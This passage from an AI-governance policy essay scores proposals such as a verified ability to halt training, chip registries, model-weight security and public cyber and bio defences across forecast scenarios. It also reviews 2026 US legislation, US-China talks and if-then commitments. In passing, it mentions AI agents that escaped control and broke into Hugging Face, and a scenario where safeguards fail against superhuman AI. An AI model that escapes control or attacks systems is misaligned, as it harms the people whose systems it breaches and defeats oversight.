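| Weight security with outside inspectors | −1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Public defences | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Public defences pass the no-harm test, but their largest regret is no smaller than that of doing nothing. V and inspected weight security have a smaller largest regret but lose a point in N. Weight security without inspectors fails by both standards.

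### Preparing to halt training

Marsh's proposed chip registry would record the owner and location of every AI chip above a certain speed. The United States could start it alone. He thinks intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's computing power without other countries' help, because large data centres run hot. The Defense Production Act probably lets officials demand the domestic figures. The second part of his proposal is a retrofit that limits a data centre to running approved models. He prefers this to unplugging chips, which would deprive AI companies of their main revenue. The retrofit would need public research money, trials in small data centres, and an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

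Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They expect to need the Off Switch for a global moratorium that might last decades, but they argue that people who doubt the alignment problem should want it too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and international instability. They say it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity could stop if it chose to.

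That is a claim of scenario robustness, but they don't test it against N. They compare four scenarios and rate the risks of each. They assume that AI becomes extremely capable even in "Light-Touch", the scenario closest to N, in which governments continue to regulate AI lightly. If AI doesn't become that capable, governments will have built an expensive system for an emergency that never happens.

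V's score of 6 in F is also for a system that nobody can yet build. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could already use physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records and trade data. But the tools a treaty would most need are still in research: meters on chips, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and it leaves out consumer graphics chips.

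In R a halt is useful only if the rival halts too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to ask how long an agreement to halt could last. The model's inputs are illustrative and come largely from the AI Futures Project. In the model, one country is six months behind the other and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months.

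If both stop, neither falls behind, but each could cheat. Both continue to add chips, and computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project started later in the pause reaches the frontier where both stopped sooner. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the burden of that monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits for at least one side.

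| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's version of Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's base case, the agreement would fail less than a third of the way through. This result depends heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps growing, and an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer. But the model leaves out the risk that letting in a rival's inspectors can expose military secrets, which has made arms control rare. And even when an agreement would benefit both countries, each may race because it expects the other to.

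These results make preparation look more valuable, since research that halves the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the agreement. They also make V's score of 2 in R look less secure. Suppose the rival trains a model in secret with probability q, and V scores −6 in R when that happens. V's expected score in R is then 2 × (1 − q) − 6 × q, which is positive only if q is below one in four.

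Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole approach. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controlling who can build AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, counting chips would no longer be enough, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, partly accepts this. It considers chips the main place to intervene but says governments may also have to restrict progress in algorithms. If dangerous models already exist, governments would also need to control how people run them.

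Each extension would give governments more power over research and ordinary products. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask people who favour such controls to say where they would stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful permanent regime as medium in their favoured scenario, although they rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. A halt limited to large data centres might fail in F, while one broad enough to succeed could lose far more than 1 point in N. The registry and the research on retrofits are closer to robust than the complete system. They avoid most of this problem because they cost little and restrict nobody until governments decide to use them.

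### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are files, so a spy who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Marsh uses "SL5" for data centres that could resist attackers with the resources of a state. Protection at that level would probably require isolated networks, vetted staff and strict limits on who can work with a model. Most of the expense and inconvenience would fall on the company.

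In N the benefit is small. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so stealing a model saves little time. In R, secure weights preserve the leader's advantage, so they score 2 in the table. But Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another. This works only if security is strong enough to keep terrorists out and weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. Security that stopped every foreign spy would remove that restraint and might make R more dangerous.

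In F, theft could give a dangerous model to a less careful developer, or put it where a halt could not be enforced. But Marsh is unsure about highly secure data centres because they could hide rapid progress, and he writes that "[b]ad security is kind of like transparency".

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories, and these evaluators could keep officials informed without relying on leaks. In the table, the evaluators are assumed to raise the score in F from −3 to 3, because officials would learn about rapid progress and rivals would not get the weights. But each evaluator is also one more person who could leak, so keeping officials informed and preventing leaks always conflict to some degree.

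Weight security has some supporters, including Winter and Bullock, who propose only voluntary standards. Barnett and Scher want research on how developers could achieve strong security and how the government could promote it. So MIRI and the people around the AI Futures Project, who both favour preparing to halt, differ on whether to secure the models first. None of these proposals would require a company to meet SL5.

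### Public defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make attacks fail than control who can build AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence could help someone assemble a dangerous virus. Software firms can release fixes faster and pay people who report flaws. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the history of the internet. Early worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The response was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster patching, with no restriction on who could own a computer. Later, tools that find software flaws far faster than any person became freely available. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had fuller access to the systems they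 were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

In N, public defences protect hospitals, schools and power grids from criminals. In R they also make attacks by foreign states less effective. They may do nothing in F, because the *AI 2027* side expects every safeguard other than alignment to fail as AI grows more superhuman. Their score of 0 in F may be too low if the first systems to escape control are only moderately capable, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Raising it to 1 would reduce their largest regret from 8 to 7, the same as for T (the publication duties and public evaluation capacity in the original table).

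Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence even against human attackers, because biological weapons appear much easier to use than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so it can be stopped at several points. That is a good argument for screening DNA orders, but an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Software patching has a similar weakness, since a small hospital may run old software for years after a fix is available.

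The cost would fall on taxpayers and on many institutions with little money to spare. Narayanan and Kapoor call the investment significant but far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they give no figure for either. They consider private programmes such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. The federal action they cite is a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks.

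### Why is support missing?

Some goals hold up across scenarios but lack the camps' support partly because the camps expect different futures. The next table uses the three simplified camps from the earlier example, each of which assigns a 90 percent probability to its own scenario and 5 percent to each of the others.

| Goal | N camp | R camp | F camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| V: a verified ability to halt training | −0.5 | 2.05 | 5.45 |
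| Weight security without outside inspectors | −0.95 | 1.6 | −2.65 |
| Weight security with outside inspectors | −0.65 | 1.9 | 2.75 |
| Public defences | 2.8 | 1.95 | 0.25 |

Weight security fits this explanation best. Inspectors would win over the F camp, but the N camp rejects weight security with or without them, because its benefits come in scenarios that the camp thinks unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few months' lead is a real example of such a belief.

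Public defences lack money because they have no constituency. Differing forecasts can't be the reason, since all three camps value these defences above zero. The F camp gains too little to campaign for them, and a hospital they save from an attack may never know it. AI companies have little reason to fight these measures or to lobby for them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of institutions to act, in a country where it has become easy to block things. Restrictions on AI companies, they argue, need only the executive branch, and people find it satisfying to place the burden on whoever creates the risk. This is an advocate's account, since their essay favours resilience, but it fits the lack of federal action on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the Asterisk essay support.

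Halting faces organised opposition as well as doubt. Marsh predicts that AI companies will be very powerful by the time governments need to verify a deal, and that they will lobby hard against any plan to unplug their chips. Nvidia's lobbying against export controls already shows that the industry will fight limits on where chips go. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its request for tools to pace AI development. But endorsing research on such tools requires almost nothing of them, and nobody has yet made them install a retrofit.

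Halting also loses support because it is associated with safety advocates. Barnett and Scher offer the Off Switch to sceptics in a paper about extinction that recommends an eventual moratorium, so an accelerationist has good reason to see building the switch as the first step towards using it. In November 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump said the same month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. His position would rule out a shared ability to halt even if nobody intended to use it soon.

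A chip registry might avoid the association. Marsh would start it with American intelligence, and hawks could use it to find smuggled chips. If hawks supported a registry for export enforcement but opposed the same registry as preparation for a treaty, that would suggest they object to the association rather than to the registry itself.

### Diplomacy and incidents in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made talks on AI one of the main results of their Beijing summit in May, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When they met in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying they also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow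 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly identical wording, except that Washington wrote "Super Intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI".

The summer's incidents gave the channel an obvious purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would likely trigger a report. But he says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold. An international channel with a threshold like California's might have missed the Hugging Face attack too.

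On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

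The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules at the same gathering. Xi's appeal committed China to nothing specific, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors.

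In 2026 there was more discussion of halting, but no known commitment to verify anything. Marsh suggests starting with an agreement to share information about AI progress and check each other's large data centres. The reported results fall well short of that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The Asia Society warns that endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies are able to evaluate models and set thresholds. The American testing centre is still too weak to do that work.

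Chip policy may have made verification harder. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Marsh argues that talks should start early because verification becomes harder as China makes more of its own chips and the world's stock of them grows.

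The measure that followed the spying allegations concerned chips, which hawks already wanted to restrict, although the allegations might have been expected to help efforts at securing model weights. Bessent did argue that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Public defences gained least from the diplomacy, because the reported agreements cover alerts, testing and military decisions, and none provides for patching software or screening DNA orders.

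Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are preparing to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. The midterms may therefore advance export controls more than they advance any of these goals.

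## How should the two tests be combined when choosing goals?

A sponsor with one legislative session and little money can't pursue every goal, and the two tests often favour different ones. How the sponsor handles the goals that fail matters more than which test comes first. A goal that narrowly fails may pass if the sponsor changes its terms, offers it as part of a trade, or writes it as a rule that applies only in some scenarios.

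### Four procedures

Suppose the sponsor is choosing among the four policies in the invented payoff table, and the three simplified camps decide which of them has support. Each camp is 90 percent sure of its own scenario.

If both tests are pass/fail, their order doesn't change the result. Only T (publication duties and public evaluation capacity) passes both, because it does no harm in any scenario and all three camps support it. The order matters when one test is used to pick a single winner. A sponsor who first picks the goal with the smallest maximum regret gets V, the verified ability to halt training, but the N camp opposes V, so no goal remains. A sponsor who starts by asking the camps is left with T.

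The order of the tests also determines which goals get studied. Asking the camps first takes less work, but the sponsor then drops V without learning that it is worth 6 points in F. Testing across possible worlds first takes more work, but it produces a list of good goals that need support. An empty pledge passes both tests in either order, because it harms nobody and everyone will sign it.

Multiplying a goal's chance of enactment by its value rules out the pledge, because its value is zero. Suppose T has a 60 percent chance of enactment, O (support for open-weight models) 30 percent, V 20 percent and L (licences for frontier training) 10 percent. If the scenarios are equally likely, T comes first with 0.8 and V second with 0.47. But the camps don't think the scenarios are equally likely. With the same chances of enactment, the N camp would choose O, the R camp T and the F camp V, so the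 method brings back the dispute about forecasts that the robustness test was meant to avoid.

The product can also mislead a campaigner, who should care about how much a campaign changes the odds. If a campaign could raise T's chance from 60 to 65 percent or V's from 20 to 30 percent, the gain would be worth 0.07 for T and 0.23 for V. The campaigner should work on V, although T has the higher product.

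The remaining procedure is to build a portfolio and judge it as a whole. If the effects of T and V are additive, the pair scores 1 in N, 3 in R and 7 in F, and all three camps prefer it to doing nothing. The portfolio thus keeps V, which both screens reject. But a portfolio spreads money and votes more thinly, and some pairs, such as O and L, largely cancel each other out.

| Procedure | What it selects here | What it discards |
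|---|---|---|
| Robustness, then support | T by the no-harm test; nothing by the regret test | Good goals that one camp opposes |
| Support, then robustness | T | The same goals, before anyone has scored them |
| Chance of enactment × value | T if the scenarios are equally likely | Differences between scenarios, and support that a campaign could win |
| Portfolio | T and V together | Concentration on a single goal |

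The portfolio loses least, provided the sponsor has scored each part separately and can say which part does harm and where. Otherwise, one measure's popularity could hide the danger of another.

### Support can change

All the screens treat a camp's refusal as a fact about the goal. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012), explain why this is often a mistake. They distinguish hard constraints such as logic and the laws of nature, which rule a proposal out, from soft ones such as economic conditions, institutions and culture. Soft constraints only make success less likely for people who try, and people can sometimes loosen them. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also ask whether a society could reach the proposed arrangement from where it is now, and whether the arrangement would then last.

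The N camp's objection to V is a soft constraint because it comes from a loss of 1 point in N, which a cheaper design might reduce enough to win the camp over. But if engineers can't build a reliable hardware off-switch, lobbying won't change that.

Opinions in Washington changed so quickly in 2026 that a feasibility estimate from March would have been badly wrong by June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an administration that dismissed the national-security risks of AI for months. After Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills, senior officials began to talk about compulsory licensing before release.

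Any advocate can claim that support for a favourite goal is coming, so the claim deserves weight only if the advocate can say who would have to change their minds, what would persuade them, and whether that could happen before the goal is needed.

### Is acceptance valuable in itself?

So far acceptance has counted as evidence or as a means of passing a law, but many political philosophers think it also matters because laws are coercive. On their view, the state wrongs people if it forces them to obey rules they have no adequate reason to accept. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the use of political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Gerald Gaus set a stricter standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), requiring that each person have sufficient reason to prefer a rule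 to having no rule on the matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "value pluralism" belongs to this tradition. If they are right, licences could be the best policy and still be illegitimate, because licences would restrict developers based on a forecast that reasonable people reject. By Gaus's standard, the three camps could justify T to one another, or T and V together, but not V alone.

Both philosophers ask what people have reason to accept, which differs from what they say when negotiating. Others need to respect the objection of someone who expects slow progress and thinks officials would use V against ordinary products, but not that of a chipmaker that opposes a registry only because it would sell fewer chips.

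The strongest reply is that a veto also coerces people, or at least leaves them exposed. When the N camp blocks V, people in F lose 6 points without being asked whether they accept the loss. The political scientist Douglas Rae made a similar complaint about unanimity rules in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). Requiring everyone's consent protects people from harmful decisions but not from the harm of leaving things as they are. A company that trains a dangerous model also imposes a risk on strangers, who could fairly demand that it justify doing so.

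A defender of the veto can answer that courts already deal with private harm, and that the state needs a special justification because nobody can opt out of it. This answer works for a biased hiring program, whose victim can sue, but works poorly for a catastrophe, after which the company may be unable to pay and the victims may be dead. So the case for waiting until everyone accepts a rule is good when the rule restricts what ordinary people may do and a mistake can be corrected, but much weaker when the rule stops a few companies from taking irreversible risks with other people's lives. Even then, before outvoting the objectors, a sponsor has reason to look for terms they could accept.

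### Trading state laws for federal rules

One way to find such terms is to trade across issues. Suppose safety advocates would gain 5 points from federal audits and lose 2 if Congress overrode state AI laws, while accelerationists would gain 4 from the override and lose 1 from the audits. Each measure alone would lack one camp's support because it leaves that camp worse off, but adopting both would give each camp a net gain of 3 points.

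In autumn 2025, Leicht proposed such a trade, offering preemption of some state AI laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. He wanted narrow but strong safety rules, and selective preemption that reached beyond frontier safety. He built on a proposal by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed two disclosure duties. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would explain how they test for and reduce frontier risks, and developers of widely used models would publish how they intend those models to behave, including with children. In return, states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. The bar would then expire, but the federal duties would remain.

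Leicht thought disclosure alone wasn't enough to make safety advocates risk their alliances, since California already required it. He wanted at least some fairly hands-off testing before release, or light regulation of the companies themselves. He also wanted the talks to begin in private. The more committed organisations would never have to endorse the deal, and could voice mild reservations while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting it.

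A week later, in *the devil you know*, Leicht responded to people on both sides who thought they could win outright. He told accelerationists that their influence in the White House had depended on few voters caring about AI, and that more voters were starting to care. He told safety advocates that populists with a poor grasp of the technology would probably replace the accelerationists they hoped to defeat.

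The trade leaves out AI ethics advocates. Ball's list would have stopped new state laws on algorithmic discrimination, their central concern, and they would have received only disclosure and existing civil rights law in exchange. States would still have been free to regulate how their own agencies, schools and mental health professionals use AI. But a bargain like this makes a bill more feasible by uniting two camps against the interests of a third, so it doesn't make the bill stakeholder-robust.

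### What became of the bargain

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Bullock works, had warned that a deal broadly acceptable to industry and other interest groups might not be feasible. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a response to the proposal, objected that it overrode state laws where they mattered most and put essentially nothing in their place. By April, Leicht's *Failing the Future* was calling the contest a draw, with no moratorium on state laws and no substantive regulation.

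A draft bill that appeared in June, the Great American AI Act, offered a political trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it together. The bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the US testing centre, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and set up a system of licensed auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

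Bullock considered this the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court had once overturned a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He favoured "one-to-one preemption", under which Congress would override state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it replaced them with federal ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against the freeze.

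Accelerationists had other possible partners besides safety advocates. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House was negotiating a different package with Senator Marsha Blackburn, which would have paired preemption with laws on children's online safety and deepfakes. That supports Leicht's warning that issues with more voter support could crowd out frontier safety.

The sponsors rewrote their draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, joined by two more members from each party. It would override state duties on developers only in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The new terms were close to what Bullock had asked for, and within weeks they won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose main objection had been the scope of preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

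Other critics thought the exchange was still uneven. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that states would lose their powers at once, while the auditing market would take years to develop. The preemption also no longer had an end date. TheZvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worried that enforcement would depend on a single Commerce Department official. If that official took no interest, nobody, including the states, could enforce the rules.

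The midterm elections then changed what each side could demand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January.

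A floor gives accelerationists little of what they were bargaining for, since companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A single strict national law could satisfy both demands, but many of the companies Schruers represents might prefer a patchwork of state laws.

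Leicht was right that accelerationists would lose bargaining power by waiting. His fear that frontier safety would lose its place looks less accurate so far, because the bill Trahan is rewriting is still about frontier safety and has become stricter. But the bill isn't law, and a president who opposes stifling AI could veto it.

Congress could have addressed ARI's complaint about timing by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal system was working. States would then have kept their audit rules until licensed federal auditors were available.

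### Agreeing on what to do if

That clause would be a contingent commitment, a rule agreed now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Contingent commitments can also settle disputes about forecasts. Suppose the camps adopt a binding rule that the government will choose O if the world turns out to be N, V if it is R, and L if it is F. The table shows how each camp values this rule under its own forecast.

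| Camp | T | T and V | Contingent rule | Contingent rule plus T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N camp | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| R camp | 1.05 | 3.1 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| F camp | 1.05 | 6.5 | 7.55 | 8.6 |

The rule gives every camp more than T does. Each camp expects to get the policy it wants and accepts the other policies only in futures it considers unlikely. The R camp would rather have T and V, but adding T to the rule removes that objection if the effects are additive. T would also help officials find out which scenario they are in.

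This agreement depends on disagreement about facts, but it isn't spurious unanimity. The rule scores 5, 2 and 8, so everyone who accepts those scores would support it whatever they believed about the future. It combines policies that would each do harm in some possible future, but avoids that harm.

Disagreement about values is harder to bargain over, because no future event would give each side its own way. David Sacks and many ethics advocates, for example, both expect something like N but want opposite policies in it. Some people may also sign in bad faith, or at least without much thought. An accelerationist who hated licences in every scenario might accept the rule because F seemed unlikely, then fight the licences if F happened. The rule would have to bind people who had since changed their minds or had never meant to keep it.

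The rule also needs a reliable trigger. With the imperfect test described earlier, which identifies the scenario correctly 70 percent of the time, the rule is worth 2.67 to the N camp, 1.52 to the R camp and 4.96 to the F camp. All three camps still prefer it to T, but the R and F camps now prefer V, which is worth 2.05 to the R camp and 5.45 to the F camp.

Late evidence does more damage. Suppose the government supports open models until it has proof of danger, and that the test works perfectly in N and R. If the proof arrives in time in F, licences bring 8 points. If it arrives too late, people have already downloaded the dangerous models and the result is −8. The F camp would prefer T unless the proof had at least a 55 percent chance of arriving in time. If the government started with V instead, late proof in F would still leave 6 points, but the N camp would lose out under V until officials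 were satisfied that progress was slow. The camps' argument about the future would therefore become an argument about what the government should do until it knows.

### If-then commitments in practice

AI companies have applied this idea to themselves. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, recommended that developers promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. In his main example, a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer has to ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help. Sceptics could accept such promises because they require little of developers if the capability never appears. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a similar voluntary pledge not to develop or deploy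 a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

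The exception is defensible, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But in a close race every company could claim the same exception, and nobody would pause. The episode also shows why the rule in the example has to be binding. A safety advocate who had accepted weaker laws because of Anthropic's promise would have lost the promise and had no way to get back the stronger laws they gave up.

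Triggers have proved hard to judge, even for a company that wanted to keep its word. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. It adopted the safeguards anyway, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was the cautious choice, but Anthropic made it alone, about its own product, and another developer with the same results could have waited for proof. Triggers written into law are also hard to judge, as California found when officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold for a report.

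Governments that haven't agreed on a trigger in advance may still act, usually with worse tools. On 12 June 2026, according to Bullock, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks whether the decision was wise depends on whom one believes about how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He is surer that the process was bad, because officials relied on powers not designed for AI and the company had no due process. A contingent rule could have settled beforehand who would decide, on what evidence, and how Anthropic could appeal, though it wouldn't have settled how serious the vulnerability was.

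The FRONTIER Act contains part of such a rule. ARI credits it with letting the government halt a model's deployment, but objects that developers would still decide whether to release a high-risk model in the first place. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If such systems never appear, as some of the N camp expect, those duties should cost companies very little. If they do appear, auditors would have to be ready beforehand, and the country has few.
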